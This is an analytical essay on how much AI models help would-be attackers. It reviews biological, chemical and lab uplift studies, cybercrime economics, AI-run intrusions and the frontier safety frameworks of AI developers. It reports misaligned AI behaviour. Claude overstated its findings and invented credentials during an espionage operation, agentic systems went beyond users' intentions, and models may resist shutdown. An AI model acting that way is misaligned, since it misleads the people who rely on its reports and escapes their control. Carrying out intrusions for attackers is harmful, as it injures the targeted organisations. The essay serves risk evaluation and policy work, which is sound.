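Plans written with a model scored 3.30 on average, compared with 3.52 for plans written without one. If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64 per cent of the time. But with only 12 teams, the exercise could easily have missed moderate help. The published scores are compatible with anything from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8.

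A team's make-up seemed to matter more than whether it had a model. Two extra teams had a model but little experience of biology or AI, and their plans scored 2.12 and 1.25, among the worst. A third knew a lot about language models but little about biology, and its plan scored 5.24, the best of all. Judging by its chat logs, this team seems to have done well because it read academic papers carefully, not because of the model. Its plan also didn't go through the final round of scoring, which lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

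OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a study of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, all working alone. Half of each group had GPT-4. Everyone answered five research questions, one for each of OpenAI's stages of threat creation: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Each question took 20 to 30 minutes.

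On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the model raised the biologists' average by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it made, though OpenAI notes that the difference would have been significant if total accuracy had been the only measure. The biologists seem to have benefited more, but they used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the public version. So we can't tell whether expertise or the version of the model explains the larger gain.

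OpenAI also argued that a lack of laboratory access or expertise was more likely to be holding attackers back than a lack of information. It reasoned that bioterrorism is rare even though participants found dangerous protocols online more easily than it had expected. The conclusion may be right, but the experiment doesn't show it, because bioterrorism would be just as rare if hardly anyone wanted to commit it.

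Newer models seem to help more with planning. Gupta and colleagues at Amazon and Nemesys Insights list a 2025 trial by Anthropic in which people with Claude Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well as people without it, and people with Claude Sonnet 4 did 1.70 times as well. Each group had only eight to ten people, and the tasks and scoring differed from those in the RAND and OpenAI studies, so the size of the improvement since 2023 is uncertain.

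### In the laboratory

A good score for a written plan means only that specialists think the plan would work. In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested what beginners could do in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. In the trial, 153 novices attempted a set of tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus, and participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

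The experiment randomly assigned 77 people to use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants received safety training but no instruction in laboratory techniques. They had to work out the procedures themselves and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. But the laboratory was fully equipped, and everyone knew what they were supposed to produce.

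The main measure was whether people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent).

The trial had only nine successes in total, so its result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters and with models multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19 per cent would succeed without models and 40 per cent with them. At the success rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

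Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in the trial, including two outside the core sequence. They estimated that access to models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent chance that the true figure was between 0.74 and 2.62. For the whole core sequence, the estimate was 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. So the models probably helped a little, may not have helped at all, and are unlikely to have tripled the success rate. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the main measure they had registered in advance.

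People with models also got further before they stopped. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the steps come in sequence. Someone who reaches the sixth step has also completed the first five, so a few capable people in one group can put it ahead at many steps. A separate analysis that accounted for the order of the steps estimated a probability of 81 to 96 per cent, depending on the task, that models helped people progress.

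The clearest gain was in growing cells. Of the people with models, 68.8 per cent succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent, a significant difference. But Hong and colleagues tested four tasks separately, and four such tests have nearly a one-in-five chance of producing at least one significant result by luck.

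Growing cells wasn't the main bottleneck. More than half of the novices managed it with only the internet, but most of that group still failed to complete the sequence because they couldn't assemble the DNA or produce the virus.

These results don't clearly support either side of the dispute over tacit knowledge. Beginners did better at growing cells than the researchers had predicted, even though the work takes sterile technique and the ability to see whether cells are healthy. Video may partly explain this, since both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful source. Assembling DNA depended heavily on choosing the right fragments and reagents, which is knowledge people can write down, but the models often got it wrong. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than people without them, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

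By the eighth week, participants with access to models had become less convinced that the models helped, while those without access had become more convinced that a model would have helped. Participants who used the models more were not measurably better at growing cells, so the result wasn't simply due to most participants asking too few questions.

### Answering questions at a computer

A study from the same period found much larger gains when the task was to answer questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight sets of biology questions and computer exercises, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5 per cent without language models and more than 17 per cent with them.

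Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate than those without, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' ratios of right to wrong answers. Accuracy itself rose about 3.4-fold, from 5 to 17 per cent. At 5 per cent, a person gets one answer right for every 19 wrong, and at 17 per cent, about one for every five wrong, so the odds differ by a factor of about four.

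The gain was large either way and appeared on seven of the eight sets. On a test of practical virology, novices scored 27.7 per cent with models and 5.1 per cent without. Experts who had only the internet and 15 to 30 minutes per question scored 22.2 per cent. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four sets both groups attempted.

Much of this evidence comes from very few people. Ten participants without a scientific background answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with models and without them. The other 47 did the programming exercises, usually one each. The ten answered many questions, so their average gain is fairly precise, but we can't be sure how well it describes other novices.

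The one set without a gain was a long virology problem for which everyone received the scientific paper they needed. The group with models scored 53 per cent, compared with 58 per cent for the group without. Zhang and colleagues suggest that much of the help a model could have given was in finding that paper. This explanation is tentative, because participants also missed part of the instructions by accident and models sometimes refused to answer.

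The models in this study and the laboratory trial were largely the same, so a difference in their quality can't explain why one produced a much larger gain than the other. The tasks differed more, because the right answer completes a task at a computer but is only the first step in a laboratory, where a beginner may not recognise a wrong answer until days of work have failed. Even at a computer, novices often trusted wrong answers. People who said they were 100 per cent confident averaged about 45 per cent accuracy with models and about 35 per cent without them.

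Both sets of results are out of date as measures of what AI can do, because the models date from mid-2025 and current ones are far stronger. Better models should get DNA fragments wrong less often, and Hong and colleagues say that newer tools specialised in biology have already reduced such errors. If those errors were a major obstacle, a repeat of the trial today could produce more completions even if the participants had no more manual skill.

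Uplift could also increase without any change in the models, as people become more used to working with AI. On one standard set of biology questions, the best model working alone scored 60.5 per cent, while novices using models scored 42.2 per cent. The novices were evidently rejecting good answers or failing to ask for them.

### Creating a plan and revising one

In the largest planning experiment, Gupta and colleagues tested whether it matters when a person turns to the model. They recruited 527 non-experts to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenarios. Most had taken at least one relevant university-level course but had not finished a degree in the field. The nuclear scenario had no minimum requirement.

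The participants formed three groups. One wrote a plan with a model's help from the start, and another wrote one without it. The third wrote a plan without the model, then returned on a second day to improve it with the model's help. Gupta and colleagues call the benefit of writing a new plan with a model "generative uplift" and the benefit of using a model to improve an existing plan "revisionist uplift". Specialists scored the plans without knowing which ones had involved the model.

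An improvement counted as material uplift only if it was statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons and was at least a tenth of the length of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, that is ten percentage points. The improvement had to meet both criteria for creating a plan and for revising one.

According to the summary of results, only the radiological plans met this standard. But the discussion describes only one significant gain, in technical quality when creating radiological plans, so it is unclear how these plans met the requirement for revision. Amazon then retrained the model and updated its filters, and Gupta and colleagues report that the new version no longer exceeded the thresholds.

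The specialists also estimated each plan's chance of delivering the weapon or, in the nuclear scenario, the stolen material. These are the averages for plans that involved the model.

| Scenario | Technical specialists: created with model | Technical specialists: revised with model | Operational specialists: created with model | Operational specialists: revised with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 12% | 11% | 17% | 28% |
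| Biological | 7% | 7% | 21% | 29% |
| Radiological | 28% | 17% | 21% | 28% |
| Nuclear | 8% | 9% | 14% | 14% |

The technical specialists thought radiological plans were much more likely to work if people had used the model from the start. Perhaps people who began alone settled on a weak approach, and the model then helped them polish it instead of replacing it. If so, help at the beginning of a plan would be more worrying than help later on. But nothing similar happened in the other scenarios.

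The operational specialists, who judged matters such as avoiding the police, preferred the revised plans in three of the four scenarios. But people who revised their plans had four more hours to work on them and a chance to see their own mistakes, and no group revised its plans without a model. Part of what Gupta and colleagues call revisionist uplift may therefore come from the second day of work rather than from the model.

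The ten-point rule can also miss large relative changes in small probabilities. The technical specialists estimated that biological plans involving the model had a 7 per cent chance of delivering the weapon. Even if the chance without the model had been zero, the improvement would have been only seven points, too small to qualify on this measure. The plans could still have qualified on another measure, such as accuracy.

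Expected harm depends on the relative change in an attacker's chance of success. If a model raised that chance from 1 per cent to 3 per cent, expected deaths from the attempt would triple, although the increase would be far below ten points. The model could therefore have made an important difference in the biological scenario despite the finding of "no material uplift". That finding may also be consistent with Anthropic's ratio of 2.53, because a score can more than double and still rise by less than a tenth of the scale.

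The specialists' estimates are uncertain. On average, technical specialists gave the biological plans a 2.6 per cent chance of causing mass casualties, while operational specialists gave them 19.6 per cent. For the chemical plans, technical specialists put the chance of delivering the weapon and the chance of mass casualties both at 11 per cent, which implies that any chemical attack that reached delivery would injure at least 100 people. About one in 20 such attacks in the historical record did. Many of those attackers may have been trying to injure fewer people, but the gap is a reason to trust the specialists' comparisons between plans more than their absolute numbers.

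Instructions that look expert are also a poor sign of uplift. Specialists rated the model's instructions as at least equal to an expert's in 69 per cent of chemical cases and 68 per cent of radiological ones, but only the radiological plans showed material uplift. People can also find expert instructions with a search engine, and those who receive them may not turn them into a better plan.

### The steps that researchers supplied

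These experiments reveal much more about execution than about ideation, because most participants never had to come up with an attack.

| Experiment | What the researchers supplied | What participants had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | Aim, location, target population and resources | Choose an approach and write a plan |
| OpenAI | Five research questions with set answers | Find and write the answers |
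| Hong and colleagues | Goals, materials and an equipped laboratory | Work out the procedures and carry them out |
| Zhang and colleagues | Biology questions and computer exercises | Solve them |
| Gupta and colleagues | Attacker profile, weapon agent, target and budget | Plan how to obtain, make and deliver the weapon |

Gupta and colleagues include the choice of agent and target in their threat chain, but they made those choices for the participants. The lone attacker in three of their scenarios had $7,500, and the nuclear smuggler had $75,000. Fixing the agent and target makes the plans easier to compare, since nobody can score better by choosing an easier target. But it also gives every participant an idea to start with, so the experiment can measure only how much a model improves the chance of carrying it out.

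Mouton's teams had more freedom. One team used a model to find a possible agent, avoided some of the harder biological work and focused on delivery. A team's viability score partly reflects such choices, but the study didn't score them separately, so its results can't show whether the models improved them.

OpenAI scored ideation separately, as the first of five stages, and GPT-4 made no statistically significant difference there or at any other stage. Ideation was also the only question on which more than a handful of people scored 9 or 10 out of 10. If many people can already get close to full marks, a model can do little to raise their scores.

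But this was ideation in a narrow sense. Answering the question well meant doing research on request, and specialists had written the correct answer in advance. That is different from a person with a grievance and no plan thinking of a method that suits them. OpenAI also scored innovation, meaning approaches that the graders hadn't anticipated, and those scores were low at every stage with or without the model. OpenAI suggests that participants may have preferred well-known techniques that they knew would work, which is also how most terrorists choose their methods.

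### Experiments on harmful ideas

Psychologists at NCITE, a counter-terrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, have tested ideation more directly by asking people to come up with the harmful idea themselves. For safety, they used much milder harms. In *AI Made Me Do It?*, Theobald, d'Amato and colleagues told 180 people online about a social threat from a fictional rival team and asked them to devise a prank against that team. Participants first spent five minutes gathering information. Sixty-four had a chatbot, 47 a talking AI avatar, and 69 only a digital notebook.

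People without AI produced the most harmful ideas for pranks, although the psychologists had expected AI to make the pranks more original, better and more harmful. People who used AI to gather information had more original ideas, but AI worked less well when people relied on it to invent the pranks.

Theobald and colleagues conclude that publicly available AI prevented harmful ideas. Hunter and Elson, from the same centre, support that interpretation with studies of people responding to a social threat, in which a language model with ethical constraints suppressed harmful ideas. They conclude that a model's effect on novelty and harm depends on how constrained it is. Safeguards may therefore explain why AI reduced harm in the prank study. If so, the result wouldn't apply to a model without them.

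Another, simpler explanation is that people with a notebook could spend the whole five minutes thinking up pranks, while the others spent some of that time typing questions and reading or listening to answers. A third group that spent five minutes with an ordinary search engine would help separate the effect of AI from the effect of having less time to think.

In one result that points the other way, people who used the chatbot to evaluate their ideas ended up with more harmful ones. Of all the results in these experiments, this is the closest to the pattern in the history of vehicle attacks and hijackings, where people responded more to seeing a method work than to hearing about it. Perhaps feedback helps more than a list of ideas because it leads people to drop the weak ones. But people seem to have chosen how to use the chatbot, and those with nastier pranks in mind may have been more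 eager to ask for its opinion.

AI did increase originality, but originality probably matters less for attacks than for pranks, since terrorists rarely try anything new. A test of originality would also not measure how much a model helps someone who has no plan by suggesting an old method that works.

Whether people would act on a machine's idea also matters. In *Examining Agentic AI-Human Collaboration in Malevolent Creativity*, d'Amato, Theobald and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people hand harmful planning to an AI system that can act independently and it goes beyond or against their intentions. People's willingness to carry out the resulting plan depended heavily on whether the system had behaved as they expected. Their trust in the system depended more on attitudes they already held.

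An AI system that plans better isn't necessarily more persuasive. It could put users off by surprising them with an ambitious plan, or keep them interested by following their instructions. But the experiment measured what people said they wished to do, and people rarely act on such wishes even when the idea is their own.

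## Cybercrime, where software can carry out the attack

Cybercrime happens on computers, so an AI model can carry out an attack as well as advise on one. Plenty of people want to commit cybercrime, usually for money. Yet most people who choose weak passwords and ignore security advice get through the year unharmed, which suggests that something besides a shortage of intent or manual skill holds attackers back.

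Florêncio and Herley tried to explain this in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). They argue that someone who attacks strangers in bulk has to make money on average, counting the attempts that fail. Knowing the name of a user's dog might occasionally open a bank account, but finding out a million dogs' names would cost far more than those accounts are worth. One bad habit is therefore not always enough to make someone a victim, although security experts often assume that an attacker will find a person's weakest defence.

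Suppose, with invented numbers, that learning the name of a user's dog takes $2 worth of work, that one user in 1,000 has that name as a bank password, and that each account opened yields $500. A thief who learned a million names would spend $2 million and open 1,000 accounts worth $500,000, losing $1.5 million. Each success brings in $500 for $2 of work, but the thief also has to pay for the 999 names that fail. If an AI model cut the cost of a name to 20 cents, the same scheme would make $300,000, without anyone having a new idea or wanting the money more.

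So an idea can be obvious, workable and still almost unused. In this case the missing ingredient is a cheap enough attempt.

### Finding victims and getting paid

Herley's *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* turns the argument into a condition that any money-seeking attacker has to meet:

*average gain per attempt > average cost per attempt*

The work of an attack includes finding victims and turning access into cash. Some attacks, such as mass emails that trick people into giving up passwords, take little more work for a million people than for a thousand, but most kinds need some work on each victim. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley argues that attackers who do this work reach far fewer people, so they need victims who are worth much more than average and whose wealth outsiders can see.

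Such victims get harder to find as they get rarer. Herley gives the example of a set of clues that is right 90 per cent of the time when one target in 100 is worth attacking. He says the same clues are right 0.09 per cent of the time when only one in 100,000 is. His figure comes from a shortcut that breaks down at high probabilities, and the full calculation gives about 0.9 per cent. At that rate, the attacker would still waste effort on more than 100 people for each good target.

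Getting paid is another obstacle. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves recruit "money mules" to pass the money on in a form that nobody can reverse. Each mule can make only one or two transfers, and Herley thinks the supply of mules limits this business more than the supply of stolen passwords does. He also cites an estimate that a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners just $2.7 million. Both examples predate the growth of ransomware into a large business. Ransomware criminals lock or steal data and demand payment directly from the victim, so getting paid is probably less of an obstacle now.

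None of this restrains attackers who aren't after money. Someone who wants to embarrass a company or wreck its systems doesn't need a way to profit from breaking in. Herley leaves open which targets are most at risk from such people.

### How offenders take up new tools

Criminologists have found that cybercriminals rarely invent technology. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, describe how a small population of skilled hobbyists in the 1980s gave way to larger communities where beginners used tools others had written. Toolmakers then found it more profitable to sell a finished service than a program that customers needed help to run. Much of today's cybercrime therefore takes little technical skill, and the harder work is administration, managing customers and collecting money.

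Hughes and his co-authors build on earlier work that treats criminals as start-up businesses. Criminals who put a technology to a new use have to overcome barriers to entry, find a way to grow, avoid bottlenecks and stay ahead of defenders, and growth stops once too many of them compete for the same victims. They have no investors to fund them through failed experiments, so most new methods spread slowly or disappear.

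Hughes and colleagues examined whether generative AI had changed this, using 97,895 threads from the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's collection of underground forums, all started between November 2022 and December 2025. They analysed about 3,200 closely, and one researcher read more than 20,000 others. They found great interest in AI but few signs that it had made criminals more capable.

Beginners got little out of coding assistants, because ready-made scripts were easier to use and already worked. People who could program used AI much as they had used search engines and reference sheets, to fix errors and write routine code, often for legal projects. Sellers advertised chatbots supposedly built for crime, but most of the discussion consisted of requests for free access, speculation about how the tools might affect hacking, and complaints that they couldn't produce usable code without a lot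 of expert help. People claiming to be the developers of one product admitted that it was only an unrestricted chatbot. The team found no credible account of anyone using AI to find a new software weakness. It also found no new targets or kinds of business, apart from speculation about news stories.

AI did catch on in trades that were already heavily automated, such as filling websites with junk to earn advertising money, running fake social media accounts, and romance scams. People in these trades still did a lot of editing and checking, and some complained that everyone was doing the same thing and that victims had grown warier.

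Hughes and colleagues argue that newcomers to the forums value companionship and identity as much as knowledge, and that people therefore overstate the danger of a chatbot as a hacking teacher. Abrahms made a similar claim about why people join terrorist groups.

Forum posts are an incomplete record, since anyone with a profitable method has a reason to keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues reply that sellers would gain customers by showing off real improvements, and that forum members did discuss AI at length where it was changing their business. That is a fair answer for the forums, but not for states or organised crime, which the study leaves out. The study also doesn't show how many beginners AI helped, because the team had a language model label each thread, including whether AI had helped someone overcome a barrier, and the model nearly always chose the wrong label.

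A tool can become part of daily work, as spellcheckers did, without letting anyone do something they couldn't do before. Two headlines about this research can therefore both be right, though they seem to contradict each other. The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* announces the findings of Hughes and colleagues, while Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* reports on a smaller study of 163 threads from 21 forums in the first seven months of 2025.

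### Intrusions run mostly by AI

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It describes an operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

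| Stage | What people did | What the AI did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Chose them | Very little |
| Surveying the target | Set the task | Nearly all of the work |
| Breaking in | Gave approval | Found and tested weaknesses |
| Going further into the network | Reviewed stolen passwords and approved access to sensitive systems | Most of the work |
| Taking data | Decided what to take | Searched and sorted it |

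The people supplied the intent, the targets and the general method, so the AI's contribution was almost entirely execution. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work. If people did only the remaining 10 to 20 per cent, a team of the same size could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. In Herley's account, the work required for each victim limits targeted attacks.

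The real gain was probably smaller. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, such as passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. The share of the work that AI did also doesn't measure uplift, because a well-funded state group could have hired people to do it. The operators relied mostly on existing, freely available tools. Hughes and colleagues cite a rebuttal that points to the high failure rate and expresses doubt that the efficiency gains made much difference.

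The approach has since spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and reports that state services, criminals and lone individuals had all run operations this way. People still chose the targets and reviewed what the AI had stolen. In one case, AI agents did nearly all of the work when criminals broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Anthropic concludes that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals.

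That seems to clash with the forum research, in which beginners gained little. Timing may explain part of the difference, because the forum sample ends in the month when Anthropic's cases begin, and AI agents have improved quickly. Anthropic also picked its most notable cases and says they aren't typical misuse. Both findings could be true if thousands of beginners make no progress while a few persistent people get a great deal done.

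*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69 per cent had used Claude to develop tools, mainly malicious software, but only 6.5 per cent had used it to move through a network they had already entered. Most therefore used AI to prepare attacks rather than to carry them out. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from about 33 per cent in the first half of that period to 56 per cent in the second, though better detection may explain part of the rise.

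Guru and colleagues also found that a user's technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of their risk score (0.28), accounting for about 8 per cent of the variation. The score measures how worrying someone's use of AI is, and the team says it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed, so the finding doesn't show that unskilled people are now as dangerous as experts. The sample also included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, which probably leaves out many people who tried something crude and gave up.

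### Splitting AI's effect into four factors

SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing AI risk, has tried to estimate which part of the problem AI makes worse. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built risk models for nine kinds of attack, from amateur email fraud to state espionage. They use a version of the general harm formula that divides the attempt rate in two:

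*expected yearly damage = number of actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success*

The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each necessary step, since the attacker has to complete them all. The team estimated each factor first without AI, then for attackers with an AI system that could solve hacking tests up to a given difficulty. They then worked out how much of the change came from each factor. The following table shows this calculation for an invented case.

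| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 100 | 150 | 1.5 | 29% |
| Attempts per actor | 10 | 12 | 1.2 | 13% |
| Chance of success | 5% | 10% | 2 | 50% |
| Damage per success | $100,000 | $110,000 | 1.1 | 7% |

Expected damage rises from $5 million to $19.8 million, almost fourfold. Because the factors multiply, each factor's share is the logarithm of its multiplier divided by the sum of all four logarithms. The shares add up to 99 because of rounding.

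With the best AI available in October 2025, estimated damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios. No factor was the main cause in every scenario, and attempts per actor was never the main cause. Estimated damage fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to a belief that AI tools would hinder experts and partly to the spread of the estimates. Some of the original estimates had a long tail of very high values, which raised the average. The estimates with AI had narrower ranges, so the average could drop even where the best guess had hardly changed.

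The numbers are also tentative because human experts, nine in all, estimated AI's effect in only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small firms. For the other eight, the team had a language model play five different experts. Where both made estimates, the model's probabilities were close to the humans', but its estimates of quantities such as the number of actors were up to 70 per cent lower. The humans' estimates of the total increase were sometimes more than ten times as large as the model's. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures to make decisions.

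The method also works poorly for attackers who take on new kinds of target. If amateurs have never attacked a heavily protected industrial plant, the numbers of actors and attempts are both zero, and multiplying them by any uplift still gives zero. Somebody has to guess, without past data, how many amateurs would try once they had AI. The team tried to get round this by comparing small and large targets of the same type. They found no clear sign that AI would draw ransomware gangs towards larger companies. For infrastructure, the number of attackers rose more at large facilities, but successful attacks rose more at small ones.

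A new kind of attack is harder still to model, because nobody can list its steps or estimate their chances of success before someone has thought of it. Murray and colleagues say this would need a different approach. They chose their scenarios partly because such attacks were already common. Each scenario starts with a type of attacker, a type of target and a method, so the risk models, like most uplift studies, provide almost no evidence on whether AI helps people find ideas. Their finding that no single factor dominates applies to known attacks.

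### What carries over to physical attacks

Cybercriminals can keep trying after they fail, an advantage that doesn't carry over to most physical attacks. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, a group that tries 30 targets has a 79 per cent chance of getting into at least one, and it loses little when an attempt fails. A person with a bomb or a knife usually gets one attempt, and failure often means prison or death. Software also gives faster feedback than laboratory work. A made-up password fails as soon as someone tries it, whereas the novices in the laboratory trial could spend days on a procedure before learning that it hadn't worked.

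The profit motive doesn't carry over to mass killing either. Most internet users are protected by the need for an attack to earn back its cost, but that need doesn't restrain someone who wants to kill a crowd. On the other hand, profit attracts large numbers of people to cybercrime and pays for the toolmakers, sellers and customer support that beginners rely on. Mass killing has no market of that size, so the spread of AI-run intrusions doesn't reliably predict how quickly terrorists would take up AI.

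AI may also reduce the effort each physical attack takes, though by less than for cybercrime. Suppose an intrusion takes 100 hours of work, all at a computer, and a physical attack also takes 100 hours, 30 of them at a computer. If AI does 85 per cent of the computer work, the intrusion falls to 15 hours and the physical attack to 74.5. Because some people attempt only what seems worth the effort, even cutting the work by a quarter could lead to more attempts. How many more depends on how many people are almost willing to attack, which we can't estimate from cybercrime because its offenders have different aims.

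Cyberattacks that cause physical harm are the exception. Murray and colleagues measure damage in dollars but note that an attack on critical infrastructure could kill people. A group with a political or apocalyptic aim could then repeat attacks with little effort and without caring about profit. As Glazzard and colleagues pointed out, nobody has confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. In a scenario where attackers target a large facility, the simulated experts thought that AI systems from late 2025 couldn't yet help much with the most sophisticated steps, but that a system able to solve every task in the hacking tests probably could.

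## What uplift evaluations should test first

Before releasing a powerful AI model, a developer has to decide which dangerous abilities to test for. The largest developers publish these decisions in safety frameworks. A framework sets thresholds, the levels of capability at which a model would become dangerous, and describes the protections the company will add if a model reaches them. For chemical and biological weapons, most thresholds concern execution.

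### What the frameworks cover

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, sets separate thresholds for known and new weapons. A model reaches the first if it can significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic chemical or biological weapon and deploy it. It reaches the second if it can replace the scarcest human expertise. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs that would otherwise have to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists to develop a weapon at least as destructive as COVID-19. Anthropic (2026) revised the second threshold in May "to better track the threat model of concern".

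OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. A model is High if it gives novices meaningful help to "create known biological or chemical threats". It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could run the whole production process through connected equipment without human involvement. OpenAI (2026) says this document "remains the foundation" of its approach, although it has since added a *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet laws in California and the European Union.

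Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets its threshold at help with CBRN weapons that gives "low to medium resourced actors" the means to do additional harm on a severe scale. In April, Google added a lower level for attacks that would do significant but not severe harm. Google's wording is the broadest of the three because it also covers giving somebody a deadlier idea, which would add to expected harm. But Google judges the help in "reference scenarios", and if a scenario names the weapon in advance, as most uplift studies do, the test doesn't measure help with choosing a method.

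Gupta and colleagues designed their experiment around frameworks like these. They found that most require three things: users who aren't experts, help that reliably leads to producing and deploying a weapon, and expert-level instruction that makes a material difference. All three assume an attacker who has already chosen a weapon. So do the thresholds for new weapons, since a team designing a new biological agent has already settled on biological weapons. Its problem is technical invention, which is part of execution.

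OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks comes closest to covering ideation, because a model can reach it by devising and carrying out new attack strategies against well-defended targets "given only a high level desired goal".

OpenAI listed persuasion among four tracked risks in the first version of its framework, but dropped it in 2025 because it didn't fit the company's definition of severe harm. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, replied that persuasion may need a society-wide response but that this doesn't excuse OpenAI from tracking it. OpenAI's newer governance document brings the risk back as "harmful manipulation", without levels, and the company says monitoring after release may suit it better than testing beforehand. Google has an exploratory threshold for it and, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025),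 has developed new tests. OpenAI's definition focuses on influence operations and elections, while Google's more broadly covers models that substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts. Neither mentions a chatbot that encourages one angry user.

Simple attacks mostly fall outside the frameworks. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI counts harm as severe only if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economic cost runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The truck attack in Nice, which killed 86 people, falls far short of that. It would meet the lower threshold in OpenAI's governance document, more than 50 deaths in a single incident, but that document's categories are CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. Helping someone plan a vehicle attack would therefore cross no threshold, though it would break the companies' ordinary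 usage rules.

A method that nobody has listed is even easier to miss. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. The scores cover the documents, not what companies do, and Anthropic has since rewritten its framework. OpenAI's rules may also reinforce the gap, because the company fully tracks only measurable risks. An ability that nobody knows how to test can at most become a research topic.

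The result of a test also depends on the baseline. For biological and chemical help, OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Google compares its models with a world without generative AI. If a company compared each model only with its predecessor, five releases that each raised attackers' chance of success by 20 per cent would all look minor, though together they would multiply it by about 2.5. But both companies consider what rival models can already do when they decide whether a release is acceptable, so small increases could still add up across the industry.

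### Help with carrying out an attack

There is a strong case for testing hands-on troubleshooting first, because past attempts to make the deadliest weapons failed at that step. Aum Shinrikyo had scientists, money and time, but its biologists couldn't tell what had gone wrong. A model that could diagnose such problems would provide help that manuals never have.

To test this, researchers could give people harmless laboratory work with a fault planted in it. Some participants would have access to a model, some only to the internet, and some to a human expert they could write to. Participants should not be told there is a fault, because noticing one is a large part of the skill. The test should also include people who are practised at using models. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, everyone had four hours of training, yet 40 per cent of the participants with models never uploaded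 an image to one. This test would not cover work outside the laboratory, such as buying materials and avoiding the police, or show how many people would attempt an attack only because they know help is available.

Ryan Brobst argues that better planning could make conventional attacks deadlier, which suggests a different priority: planning and logistics for simple attacks. These are the attacks people actually commit, and a model can do most of the planning in text. But simple attacks need little planning, and American plots that escaped detection usually went ahead without such help. So a test would have to measure how well a plan worked and whether anyone noticed it, not just whether it went ahead.

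Researchers could have teams do something harmless in secret, such as moving marked parcels across a city by a deadline while other participants try to spot them. Half the teams would use an AI model and half a search engine. Researchers have to rely on experts to guess whether a written attack plan would work, but these teams could carry out their plans in full. The test would still reveal little about why police catch real plotters, because paid volunteers have no grievance to boast about and no informants among their friends.

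Autonomous action could matter more than either, because an AI system that does the work itself would reduce the need for skill, patience and accomplices. OpenAI already tests whether its models can order materials online, but it treats the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction as a research topic rather than a tracked risk.

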